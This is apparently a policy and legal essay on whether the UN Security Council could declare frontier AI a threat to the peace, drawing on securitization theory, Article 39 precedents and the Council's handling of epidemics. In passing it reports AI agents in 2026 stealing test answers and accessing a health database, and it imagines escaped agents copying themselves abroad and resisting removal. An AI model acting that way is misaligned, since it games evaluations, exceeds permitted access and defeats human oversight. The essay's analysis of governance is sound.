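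Its founders did not recommend securitizing issues either. They worried that talk of security would put the state at the centre and lead to escalating responses outside legal and political limits, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). Claudia Aradau goes further, in Rataj's summary, and considers security undemocratic by nature because it depends on exclusion and extraordinary measures.

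Other critics think the theory is too loose to apply reliably. Stritzel (2007) found that it had internal tensions and that its concepts were often too vague. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* adds that the founders treated the audience as passive listeners who only say yes or no. That view is a problem at the UN, where Council members are both speakers and audience at the same meeting and can agree that a danger exists while refusing to let the Council handle it.

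Later researchers also noticed that governments deal with many grave dangers without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore distinguish a logic of threat from a logic of risk. Under the threat logic, there is usually an enemy, and survival justifies exceptional action. Under the risk logic, the harm is diffuse and in the future, so governments take precautions and keep managing it. Both differ from normal politics, in which governments weigh the issue against other goods.

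### Who says what is in danger

The speakers at the UN have disagreed about what needs protecting as much as about how to protect it.

| Speaker | What the speaker wants to protect | What the speaker has asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Humanity, and citizens of every country | Common baselines and tests for frontier AI, with independent oversight |
| Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Humanity, and people's control over AI | Incident reporting; testing standards (Altman and Amodei); licensing (Bengio) |
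| France | International security, as dangerous expertise spreads | Common rules and a global mechanism within the UN |
| United Kingdom | The public, from disasters that companies cannot prevent alone | Global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| China | Human control over AI, and each country's access to it | An early global framework centred on the UN |
| Russia | Human control over AI, and each state's authority | National controls, and dialogue by consensus |
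| United States | Its lead over China | No new global controls |

Researchers speak of macrosecuritization when the referent object, the thing to be protected, is humanity as a whole. Bengio made a move of this kind in September 2026 when he described a danger that "none can contain alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Altman also wanted to protect something other than survival. Xinhua reports his principle that people must remain at the centre of decisions about AI, a place they could lose without anyone dying.

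The measures requested are much milder than the language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting duties are standard in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, so governments can impose them on AI companies through normal politics. They think a scheme to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably need securitization first. Bengio's licensing proposal and Morocco's suggestion of a binding resolution, modelled on the one about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, come close to such a scheme. Most of the other requests treat AI as a risk to be managed through normal politics.

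Asking for modest measures is sensible because governments can agree to them without accepting that humanity might die out. But it also makes the Council's record look worse, because the Council did not endorse even incident reporting, which it could have done without treating AI as an emergency.

### What studies of speeches have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied thirty codes to passages in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the press, then counted how often the codes appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". Passages about catastrophe overlapped with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization". Some of those passages may concern control in other senses, but the pattern suggests that people who feared a catastrophe were seldom thinking about armies.

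Official texts differed sharply. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20 per cent of the coded passages and militarisation for under 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3 per cent and militarisation for 11 per cent, and the commission referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast largely to the institutions' different mandates. That is plausible, but the texts were also issued four years apart under different presidents, and a sample of 25 is too small to separate these causes. Scientists' statements mostly presented humanity as what needed protection.

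*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) is a larger study of Chinese speeches at the UN itself. It covers 794 documents from Chinese diplomats in 2024 and 2025. AI made up just under 4 per cent of the coded passages. When AI appeared alongside another theme, that theme was development in 40 per cent of cases, governance in 29 per cent and security in 13 per cent.

Security accounted for 23 per cent of all coded passages, so the diplomats linked AI to security less than their overall attention to security would predict. Governance accounted for under 8 per cent, which makes the link between AI and rule-making more distinctive. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found that the speeches left out surveillance and enforcement, which is consistent with China's silence about inspections in the Council.

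The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese figures may combine worries about unreliable AI systems with worries about hostile states. The speeches also predate the break-ins of summer 2026. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that China had come to treat AI as a security threat at the UN by the end of 2025. Its diplomats presented AI mainly as something poorer countries should have more of.

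### From five speeches to 128

Every September, leaders address the General Assembly in its General Debate. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017) explains that a central purpose of these speeches is to put a government's view on the public record, and that smaller states have few other chances to do so. The speeches are therefore a fair guide to the concerns governments want to make known.

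Five delegations raised AI in 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The Digital Watch Observatory, which tracks digital policy, counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in 2023. In 2026, 128 speeches mentioned it, about two-thirds of the total, and the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

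That is a remarkable rise in attention, but a mention can be a single sentence. In 2023, 94 speakers mentioned a digital subject of some kind, but those passages made up only 2.5 per cent of the text of all speeches.

A count also gives an alarmed speech the same weight as a dismissive one. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of extracts from 2023, places Israel and the United Kingdom among the advocates of serious global action and calls Malta completely dismissive. Two months earlier, Malta had told the Security Council that it had a responsibility to anticipate threats from AI. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations* reports that leaders spoke about both existential threats and unequal access to technology in that year's debate.

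Even the word "control" is ambiguous. Rahman named it as one of the main concerns of 2026, but he was warning about a few countries and companies controlling the technology that shapes everyone's future. People who fear loss of control worry that nobody will control it. Some governments may have meant both, and readers cannot tell from the number 128 how many meant either. The number also counts Malta and the United States equally, though only the United States can veto a resolution.

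### What security framing could gain and cost

Presenting AI as a security threat has the obvious benefit of drawing attention to it. A meeting on international security brought three chief executives before the Council in September 2026, and a meeting on technical standards probably would not have. But the attention faded fast, and a month later the Council was discussing shipping. AI also overtook climate change as a topic in the General Assembly, where speakers raised access and accountability as well as danger, so governments will discuss AI even when it is not presented as a security threat.

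Speed is a better argument for treating AI as a security threat. If an AI system escaped, governments might have only days to isolate networks, and they would lose some of that time arguing over whether the escape was serious enough. Accepting the threat in advance would avoid that delay. But fire brigades respond within minutes under ordinary law because they already have procedures in place, and governments could prepare for an AI accident in the same way.

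Security framing can also make an issue a higher priority for governments. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national fears can be a first step towards cooperation, since states dismantled biological weapons programmes for their own reasons before negotiating the convention that banned them. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that protecting humanity from nuclear risk depends on states seeing it as part of their own national security.

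The history is mostly discouraging, though. Uchaev and Kvartalnov conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The great powers acted together against biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, but they probably gave up little they wanted to keep. Frontier AI is worth far more to them than what they gave up then. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) presents the atomic bomb as a warning of how states can adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then become locked into it.

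The most serious danger of treating AI as a security threat is an arms race. When one state builds up its defences, others cannot tell whether it plans to attack, so they build up too and everyone ends up less safe. Researchers call this the security dilemma. In AI, it could make governments less cautious and, at the extreme, tempt one of them to bomb a rival's data centres before the rival pulls too far ahead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that the effect depends on which threat governments have in mind. A state that makes its AI companies block work on biological weapons protects other countries too, whatever its motive. The argument is weaker for loss of control, where the safest step may be to slow down, which a government afraid of losing a race won't want to do.

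Secrecy would be especially harmful here, because outsiders learned what happened in July 2026 largely from the log that Hugging Face reconstructed, and a defence ministry might have classified that log. Some secrecy is useful, though, because criminals and terrorists will find it harder to steal a dangerous system if companies guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Governments can protect the weights and still publish accident reports.

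Smaller states would have reason to object if AI became the Council's business, since most of them have no seat. Hobson (2023) raises this worry in the subtitle of *Existential security*, which asks whether the concept means safeguarding humanity or "globalising power". Defenders of the Council can answer that so few countries build frontier AI that an agreement among them would address most of the problem. They can add that Guatemala gave the Council its most precise proposal on loss of control without having a seat. But speaking is a poor substitute for voting, especially for countries that would suffer from an accident they did nothing to cause.

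Rights and development could also get less time and money if governments came to see the Council's work on AI as more important. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the Council discussed AI in war in September 2025, and that the General Assembly met the next day on AI's social, economic and scientific effects. Bareis and Ackerl, who criticise the debate about AI catastrophe, argue that the catastrophe story is already shaping policy and narrowing political choices. The danger is smaller if the Council confines itself to AI emergencies that cross borders and lets the rest of the UN handle discrimination, jobs and access to AI. On balance, that narrow role seems worthwhile, but declaring AI in general a security threat does not.

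### Whether the permanent members have accepted the claim

The permanent members are the most important audience because they hold vetoes. As of early December 2026, they had not accepted the claim in the sense the theory requires.

Of the Security Council's permanent members, France comes closest to treating AI as a security threat. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, it was the only one to back the December 2025 joint statement initiated by Slovenia. Britain, China and Russia accept at least part of the warning but have not offered the Council any authority to act on it, and the United States rejects any new global controls.

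American officials have quite successfully framed AI as a security issue, but with the nation as what needs protecting and China as the threat. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

The political scientist Nathan Sears expected this kind of outcome. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. He concluded that efforts to protect humanity fail when great powers fear each other more than they fear the shared danger. He traced this to the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of political leaders. Washington's reversal between 2023 and 2025 suggests that leaders' beliefs can probably change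 fastest, although the break-ins of 2026 did not change them back.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees a slower route to acceptance. States that repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" may gradually create customary international law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. But that phrase comes mainly from the debate on weapons. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it, and the United States is objecting openly.

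The United States and China nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They made it outside the UN, in the same week as the Council's September meeting. Each government apparently thinks an AI accident could be serious enough that the other would need to know about it, and neither had to call AI an existential threat to make the deal.

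## When AI could count as a threat to the peace

The Council can discuss AI, but it cannot impose binding measures until it makes a finding under Article 39. It has never made such a finding about AI. Its past practice would support one about a serious cross-border accident or a terrorist plot. A finding that frontier AI development as a whole threatens the peace would go beyond that practice, but probably not beyond what the Charter allows.

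### What Article 39 requires

Article 39 covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. The last two imply that somebody has used force, so a threat to the peace is the only category likely to cover an AI system that acts without anyone's direction.

The Charter does not define these terms. Bolivia and the Philippines proposed definitions of aggression at the San Francisco conference in 1945, but the drafters left the whole decision to the Council. Its members decide by voting on a resolution, and no rule sets a standard of proof. The resolution usually contains a line "determining" that a particular situation threatens international peace and security.

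Hans Kelsen, who wrote one of the first full commentaries on the Charter, concluded in 1950 that the Council had complete discretion to decide what a threat to the peace is. Michael Akehurst's textbook on international law says that a threat to the peace seems to be whatever the Council says it is. The novelty of AI is no obstacle. Security Council Report explains that lawyers widely regard the Charter as technology-neutral because its rules depend on effects, not on the means that produce them.

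Council members are equally free to find no threat to the peace. The genocide in Rwanda began on 7 April 1994, but the Council did not find a threat to the peace there until 17 May, when hundreds of thousands of people were already dead. No court could have ordered it to act sooner. If humans were losing control of an AI, the freedom not to act would be the more worrying side of the Council's discretion, because a few days' delay could matter more than a badly reasoned resolution.

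The Charter loosely limits what the Council can find to be a threat to the peace. Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, which include preventing threats to the peace and respecting the equal sovereignty of states. This would probably rule out a finding that members knew to be false, such as one they had invented to cripple a rival's AI industry, but it would allow an honest mistake about a disputed risk.

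### Whether a court can overturn a finding

The best-known ruling on the limits of Article 39 came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with atrocities against civilians. Tadić argued that the tribunal was unlawful because the Council had no power to create one.

In October 1995 the tribunal's appeal judges decided that they could examine this objection, then rejected it. They held that the Charter does not place the Council above the law, and that the Council's power to decide that a threat to the peace exists is "not a totally unfettered discretion" and has to stay at least within the Charter's purposes and principles. But they called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, and said that by settled practice even a purely internal war could count as a threat to the peace.

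The *Tadić* decision is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. By the appeal, Tadić no longer disputed that the war had threatened the peace, so the judges did not have to test the Council's finding against a serious challenge. They were also ruling on whether their own court had been lawfully established, and it is unclear how far other courts may go in reviewing the Council's decisions. One of the judges, Li Haopei, thought that even this much review was beyond their powers.

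The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has avoided saying clearly whether it can review Council decisions. In 1971 it stated that it had no power of judicial review over UN bodies, but it still considered objections to a Council resolution on Namibia. It had a better opportunity to settle the question in 1992, when Libya sued the United States and the United Kingdom over the Council's demand that it surrender two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. The court refused to protect Libya while the case continued, because Council decisions took priority over the treaty Libya relied on. The parties dropped the case in 2003, before any judgment on the merits. Even Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented partly in Libya's favour, thought that only the Council could make an Article 39 finding.

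Lawyers who want judicial review of the Security Council's findings point out that permanent members can veto any finding against themselves, while other states have only the courts as a check. Opponents answer that the Charter's drafters declined to give the International Court of Justice the final say on the Charter's meaning, and that states would hesitate to carry out an urgent order that a court might cancel years later. The opponents' reading of the Charter is probably the better one. Court cases can take years (the Lockerbie case lasted eleven), and an escaped AI system might do its damage in a week, so the dispute would hardly matter at first in an AI emergency.

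National or regional courts could still strike down laws that carry out a Council decision. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he was on a Council terrorism list. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had been given no fair chance to defend himself. The court reviewed the regulation but did not rule on the Council's resolution. An AI company could try the same argument against a national law that carried out a Council order to shut down its servers.

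### From war between states to weapons programmes

The Council's idea of a threat has grown a great deal since 1945.

| Year | What the Council found to be a threat | How it widened the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | The war in Palestine | This was the Council's first finding of a threat under Article 39. |
| 1966 | The situation in Southern Rhodesia | The main problem was how a white minority governed one territory. |
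| 1977 | South Africa's acquisition of arms | The Council objected to a state obtaining weapons, in light of its policies. |
| 1992 | Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and meet the Council's demands | A refusal to cooperate became part of the threat. |
| 1992 | The human tragedy in Somalia's civil war | Suffering within one country was enough. |
| 2001 | The attacks of 11 September and any act of international terrorism | The finding covered a whole category of conduct and named no state. |
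| 2006 | North Korea's claimed nuclear test | The danger came from a weapons programme, without an attack. |

The Council later called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat as well, although nobody had intended it.

Members explained some of this growth in a presidential statement of 31 January 1992, at the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government. With the Cold War over, they agreed that non-military sources of instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. An AI accident that crippled hospitals or food supplies would easily fit that list, although it does not mention technology.

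People who quote that sentence in favour of Council action often leave out the next one, in which the leaders asked the UN membership as a whole, working through the appropriate bodies, to deal with these problems. They described threats without necessarily making them the Council's responsibility. They were much firmer about weapons of mass destruction in the same statement, calling the spread of all such weapons a threat and committing Council members to preventing the spread of technology for researching or producing them.

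The Center on International Cooperation found that AI's implications for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped", and counted this among five gaps that leave the Council poorly prepared. It wanted members to clarify when AI-related dangers amount to a threat to the peace. That would be useful, but the Center was writing about AI in conflict, and its main examples were targeting, cyberattacks and disinformation. A clarification focused on conflict could leave out a peacetime accident at a company.

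### An incident that crosses borders

A specific accident would give the Council the strongest basis for a finding about loss of control, because members could name the system, the victims and the countries affected. The break-ins of summer 2026 had some of these features. Barrot's essay, which Puel published, calls Hugging Face a Franco-American platform, and the Australian government's database was outside the United States. But on the facts made public, agents that steal test answers or open a set of health statistics do not threaten international peace.

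If agents had instead copied themselves onto servers in a dozen countries, were disrupting power stations and hospitals, and kept coming back after engineers removed them, the situation would very likely qualify as a threat to the peace. The Charter sets no minimum number of deaths, and the Council could act before anyone died, since a threat concerns what may happen next.

Some lawyers read "peace" narrowly, as the absence of armed force between states, but even they could accept a finding of a threat to the peace in this case if one government might mistake the agents' actions for an attack by another and retaliate. The threat would then come as much from how frightened governments might react as from what the agents were doing. This is a good basis for a resolution because members could agree on it even if they disagreed about whether AI might ever endanger humanity.

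The Council could find it harder to show that the danger from an AI incident is continuing than to show that it is severe enough. The Council condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a threat the next day, when more attacks seemed possible. Its finding against Libya came more than three years after the Lockerbie bombing, but rested on what Libya was still refusing to do. If engineers had already contained an AI system, members would need to point to a continuing danger, such as stolen copies of the model or a company's plan to run it again unchanged.

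The Security Council could find a threat to the peace under Article 39 without deciding who was to blame, which is a question for the separate law of state responsibility. This matters because, as Security Council Report points out, investigators who trace a cyber operation to a particular device may still not know who ordered it. If an AI system escaped, it could be that no one ordered its actions, and other governments might reasonably suspect that an intelligence agency was using the accident as cover.

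The Council has blamed the wrong group for an attack before. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed almost 200 people on trains in Madrid, it adopted a resolution that blamed the Basque group ETA, but the bombers were Islamist militants. The resolution's finding that the attack was a threat to peace and security did not depend on who had carried it out, so members could have left out ETA's name.

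Evidence for a finding that an AI system threatens the peace should therefore show that the system is active, which countries it has reached, what harm it is doing or could soon do, and why its operator cannot stop it. Activity logs from both the developer and the victims would be the most useful evidence. Confirmation by technical agencies in two countries that are not allies would make the evidence much harder for a permanent member to dismiss.

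### A state's reckless development

A government might allow or order a laboratory to keep training a system that had repeatedly escaped from its tests. The nearest precedents are South Africa in 1977 and North Korea in 2006, when the Council found that what a government was acquiring or building threatened the peace. Neither finding required proof that the government intended to attack.

In both cases, however, the government was defying a known demand. The Council had called for an arms embargo on South Africa years earlier, and had told North Korea to suspend its missile programme three months before the nuclear test. No treaty or Council resolution limits what a state may do with frontier AI, so members would be calling development reckless without having agreed what careful development is. Security Council Report cites a voluntary UN norm that states should not knowingly let others use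 their territory for wrongful acts with digital technology, but the norm fits a state that tolerates a gang of hackers much better than one where a laboratory has an accident.

Legally, a state can threaten the peace without breaking any rule. But Council members would find it easier to vote against a government that had ignored a shared standard than against one that had taken a risk they disliked. Common testing baselines, like those Guterres requested in November 2026, could therefore help the Council find a threat to the peace under Article 39, even if they were not binding.

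A 1946 case offers some guidance on how close a danger must be to count as a threat to the peace. Poland asked the Council to act against Franco's Spain, alleging among other things that German scientists there were researching new weapons. A sub-committee of Council members concluded that Spain was a "potential menace" but not yet a threat under Article 39, so the Council could not order enforcement measures. A government that merely runs a careless AI programme looks more like Spain than like North Korea after its test. Later practice is less strict, but the distinction is sensible because the Council should be able to take a danger seriously before it can impose sanctions.

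The Council's handling of Libya suggests a way around the difficulty. In January 1992 the Council, without invoking Chapter VII, asked Libya to cooperate with the Lockerbie investigation. Two months later it treated Libya's failure to comply as part of a threat to the peace. Members could likewise ask a government to explain an AI accident and share its safety tests, and consider finding a threat to the peace only if it refused. They would then be judging conduct they could observe. Without such a refusal, they would depend on leaked documents, former employees or intelligence reports, which the accused government would dispute and other members could not check.

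A finding that an AI programme threatens the peace would work best against a country that hosts large data centres but has no veto and no powerful ally. The United States and China can block findings against themselves, even though a reckless programme in either country would do the most harm. A state could also misuse the argument for such a finding, since any government behind in the AI race has an interest in calling the leader reckless.

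### Misuse by a non-state group and France's argument

The legally easiest case for the Council would be a terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The Council already treats international terrorism in general as a threat to the peace, and resolution 1540 of 2004 treats the spread of weapons of mass destruction the same way, so members would hardly need a new finding about AI. The Council would not have to show that a government was responsible, and the group's intent would normally be clear. Investigators could use ordinary evidence such as seized computers, intercepted messages and the AI company's record of what the group had asked its model to do.

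An imminent attack would strengthen the case, but the Council has not required one. Its findings on terrorism and proliferation cover continuing dangers with no specified date or target. The threat would be severe enough if the group were seriously trying to acquire the means of mass killing.

France's main argument in September 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation summarises it, was that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. This reasoning is sound and quite conservative. Council members promised in 1992 to prevent the spread of technology for making weapons of mass destruction, and a model that can guide an amateur through making such weapons spreads that technology very efficiently.

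The argument applies much more easily to misuse than to loss of control, because it depends on a person who wants the dangerous knowledge rather than a system that acts on its own. One could extend it by arguing that an escaped system might use the same expertise against people. But that danger depends on the escape, so a government that doubts such escapes are possible has no reason to accept the extension.

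Barrot gave a separate reason that does cover loss of control. In his essay for Puel, he wrote that the summer's incidents showed AI models acting outside the limits their designers had set, that such models were a very real threat, and that France had judged the risk serious enough for the Council. He was explaining why the Council should meet, and he did not claim that the incidents met the test in Article 39.

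By November, France had returned to more established threats. According to *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (Kilani, 2026), French ambassador Jérôme Bonnafont reminded the Council that its September meeting had covered both malicious use and possible loss of control. But he linked only military and malicious uses to international peace and security. He wanted sanctions committees to take new technologies into account and states to keep terrorists from acquiring them. The Council can pursue both measures without deciding anything new about AI.

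### Frontier AI development as a general threat

Bengio told the Council in September that it faced "an unprecedented threat", according to BNN Bloomberg. Could members determine that a threat to the peace exists based on such a warning, without a particular accident or country to point to?

The Security Council has made general findings of a threat to the peace before, on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of international law and cyber operations by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, says the Council could do the same for certain types of cyber operation, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, before any attack had happened. By the same logic, the Council could make a general finding about AI systems that escape control.

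Legal scholars disagreed over whether the Council could declare a general danger a threat to the peace after it used such findings to impose duties on every state. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that Chapter VII allows the Council to respond to particular situations but not to legislate for all states. Stefan Talmon argued two years later that the Council can legislate, within limits, and that its findings may cover abstract dangers. States mostly settled the matter in Talmon's favour by carrying out the resolutions. Their acceptance is a less helpful precedent for AI, because almost every government already opposed terrorism and did not want terrorists to have nuclear weapons, while many governments want more AI.

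Russia called in 2023 for years of expert discussion first, according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, and that position has some merit here. Years of study would be absurd during an accident, but not before the Council declares an entire field of research dangerous. Frontier models help with medicine and teaching as well as hacking, and a finding against their development would cover all of these uses.

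A narrower text would be easier to defend. In 1992, Council members called the spread of weapons a threat, not nuclear physics. They could find that the loss of human control over AI systems capable of mass harm threatens international peace, without extending that finding to ordinary AI development. Every permanent member says it wants to avoid such a loss of control. Members would still have to agree on which systems are capable of mass harm, and neither the United States nor Russia wants an international body to decide that.

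The difficulty is showing imminence, since the harm under discussion includes human extinction and is clearly severe enough. Sceptics can argue that Article 39 requires an existing threat, while loss of control on that scale is a forecast. The best reply is that every threat is partly a forecast. A real chance of catastrophe can exist today even if the catastrophe is years away, much as a nuclear programme is dangerous before anyone has built a bomb. This reply is convincing if the chance is more than speculative, which only technical evidence can show. The Council would want a statement from the Scientific Panel that systems already have the abilities needed to escape and resist recall, supported by tests that outside experts had repeated. The panel's preliminary report did not contain such a statement.

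No state would be responsible for a general threat or need to have intended it. This makes the finding less accusatory, but it also leaves the Council with no obvious addressee for its orders. The Council probably has the legal authority to make the narrow finding now, but the evidence does not yet support it and too few members would vote for it.

### What the Council can do without a finding

The Security Council can debate AI without making a finding under Article 39, so a member that agrees to a debate concedes nothing about whether AI threatens the peace. Those who object to the Council discussing AI often confuse the two. The United States, for example, could accept a briefing on an AI accident and still vote against every measure proposed afterwards.

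Article 34 gives the Council an option between holding a debate and finding a threat to the peace. It lets the Council investigate whether a dispute or situation is likely to endanger international peace and security if it continues. Security Council Report suggests that disagreements over who carried out a cyber operation, or over its effects, could qualify. An AI accident that damaged another country's systems would fit at least as well. The Council could investigate without first asserting that a danger exists, which is useful for AI because so much of the evidence is privately held.

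The first inquiry of this kind began in December 1946, when the Council sent a commission to investigate violence along Greece's northern borders. The commission took evidence there and reported the following year. An AI commission would need engineers, and it would mostly examine logs and model weights and interview staff. Like any investigators the Secretary-General sent, it would depend on the host government's cooperation.

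An investigation would also have to pass a vote. The permanent members declared at San Francisco in 1945 that they could veto an investigation, though not a discussion. In 1959 the Council found a partial way round this, after Laos accused North Vietnam of supporting an armed rebellion. France, Britain and the United States proposed a sub-committee to hear statements, receive documents and make inquiries. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the Council's president ruled that setting up a sub-committee was a procedural matter, which could not be vetoed, and it went ahead. Nine members could try the same method after an AI accident. The United States would have some difficulty arguing that the method was no longer lawful, because it helped to devise it.

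## What the Council did about epidemics and climate change

Epidemics and climate change can kill people and destabilise countries without an attack, so the Council's record on them is the closest guide to how it might treat an AI accident. Since 2000 it has adopted several resolutions on epidemics but none devoted to climate change.

| Date | Subject | Vote | How the Council described the danger | Main requests |
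|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | HIV/AIDS (resolution 1308) | Unanimous | It "may pose a risk to stability and security" if unchecked | Training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers |
| September 2014 | Ebola in West Africa (resolution 2177) | Unanimous | It "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Medical aid and open borders |
| October 2018 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (resolution 2439) | Unanimous | The armed conflict was the threat, not the disease | An end to fighting by armed groups |
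| July 2020 | COVID-19 (resolution 2532) | Unanimous | It is "likely to endanger" peace and security | A ceasefire and a 90-day humanitarian pause |
| February 2021 | COVID-19 (resolution 2565) | Unanimous | The same wording as in 2020 | Pauses in fighting for vaccination |
| December 2021 | Climate change (draft) | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention | No text, because Russia vetoed the draft | Climate risk in conflict prevention, and a report |

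### HIV/AIDS: a narrow resolution about peacekeepers

Richard Holbrooke, President Clinton's ambassador to the UN, got the Council to discuss HIV/AIDS in January 2000, with Vice-President Al Gore in the chair. In July the Council adopted an American draft as resolution 1308, which the United Nations (2000) called the Council's first resolution on a health issue.

The resolution passed unanimously despite considerable doubt. According to Rushton's *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* (2009), the Russian and Chinese representatives did not speak at either meeting, and many of the countries that supplied peacekeepers apparently opposed the text. Britain supported it in public, but Rushton obtained telegrams in which the Foreign Office worried that the draft "does not obviously fall within the Security Council's competence". He thinks it passed partly because no permanent member wanted to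 be seen vetoing a resolution on such a tragedy.

Members also kept the text weak. The sentence about a "risk to stability and security" is in the preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, where negotiators often put claims they cannot agree to act on. The operative paragraphs, where the Council requests action, are almost entirely about peacekeepers. Two days before the vote, the draft still contained a promise that the Council would "remain actively seized of the matter", but negotiators removed it.

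The resolution worked within its narrow field. UN missions had hardly dealt with HIV before 2000. By 2009 most of the major ones had full-time AIDS advisers, and they had to offer all their staff free, voluntary testing. The Council could bring this about because the UN runs the missions. The UN runs no AI laboratories, so the Council could not change their practices in the same way. The large sums for fighting AIDS came from elsewhere, including an American programme and the Global Fund, which grew out of a General Assembly session.

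The Council's interest then faded, partly because the evidence was poor. In 2005 Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins reported to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, that writers on HIV and armies kept recycling weak statistics. Rushton believes this helped push the subject off the Council's agenda. The Council returned to the subject in 2011, but according to Pavone's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, it no longer called the disease even a potential threat. Rushton and Colin McInnes concluded in *HIV, AIDS and security* (2010) that both the political consensus and the evidence had been weaker than people assumed. Anyone who brings AI to the Council with claims that go beyond the evidence risks the same loss of interest.

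### Ebola: the Council's clearest finding

The Council was much bolder about Ebola in West Africa. By September 2014 cases were doubling about every three weeks, and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asking for a coordinated international response. A health worker told the Council by video from Liberia that people were sitting at the gates of treatment centres, "literally begging for their lives". About 130 states co-sponsored the Council's resolution on the outbreak, the most ever, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response* (2014).

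Although the Council determined that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, it imposed no binding measures. It asked governments to send field hospitals and staff and to lift border restrictions, and it asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. For technical content, it relied on the World Health Organization (WHO), which had already published a plan for ending the outbreak.

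Ban announced the UN's first emergency health mission at the same meeting. He had proposed it the day before in letters to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Council, according to a United Nations review of the mission. The General Assembly, not the Council, gave the mission its mandate (International Peace Institute, 2017).

The resolution's effect is hard to separate from that of the other aid efforts that month. The United States had already announced a large operation, and many governments announced new pledges at the Council meeting. Pavone seems right that the Council's role was symbolic, since it ordered nothing, but also crucial for raising money and coordinating the response. The request to lift travel restrictions probably achieved less. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed the WHO's performance, found that travel restrictions had done political,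 economic and social harm to the affected countries. Some of these restrictions predated the resolution, so they do not prove that governments ignored it. The panel also blamed the WHO for "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency over the epidemic, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

The Global Observatory suggested in December 2014 that the Council might be widening the concept of a threat to the peace. Members were more cautious in 2018, when Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were fighting. They called the conflict, rather than the disease, the threat, and asked the groups to stop fighting so that health workers could work. The Council acted nine months before the WHO declared an international emergency, but the groups kept fighting. Gunmen killed a WHO doctor, Richard Mouzoko, at a hospital in Butembo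 in April 2019, and the outbreak lasted until June 2020.

### COVID-19: a hundred days of negotiation

COVID-19 killed far more people than either Ebola outbreak, yet the Council took much longer to agree on a response. On 23 March 2020 Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. On 9 April he told the Council that the pandemic could lead to more unrest and violence. Pavone treats this briefing as a use of Article 99, although the usual short lists of formal alerts omit it. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support the ceasefire appeal.

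The main obstacle was a reference to the WHO. The Trump administration accused the organisation of covering up China's mishandling of the disease and had suspended its funding. China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO and opposed any criticism of its own conduct. According to Pavone, the United States also wanted the text to say "Wuhan virus". In early May negotiators thought they had found a compromise, which mentioned only the UN's "specialized health agencies". The United States rejected that too on 8 May, as CNN (2020) reported, by which time the disease had killed more than 270,000 people. An American official said China had "repeatedly blocked compromises", according to a press summary by the health-policy organisation KFF.

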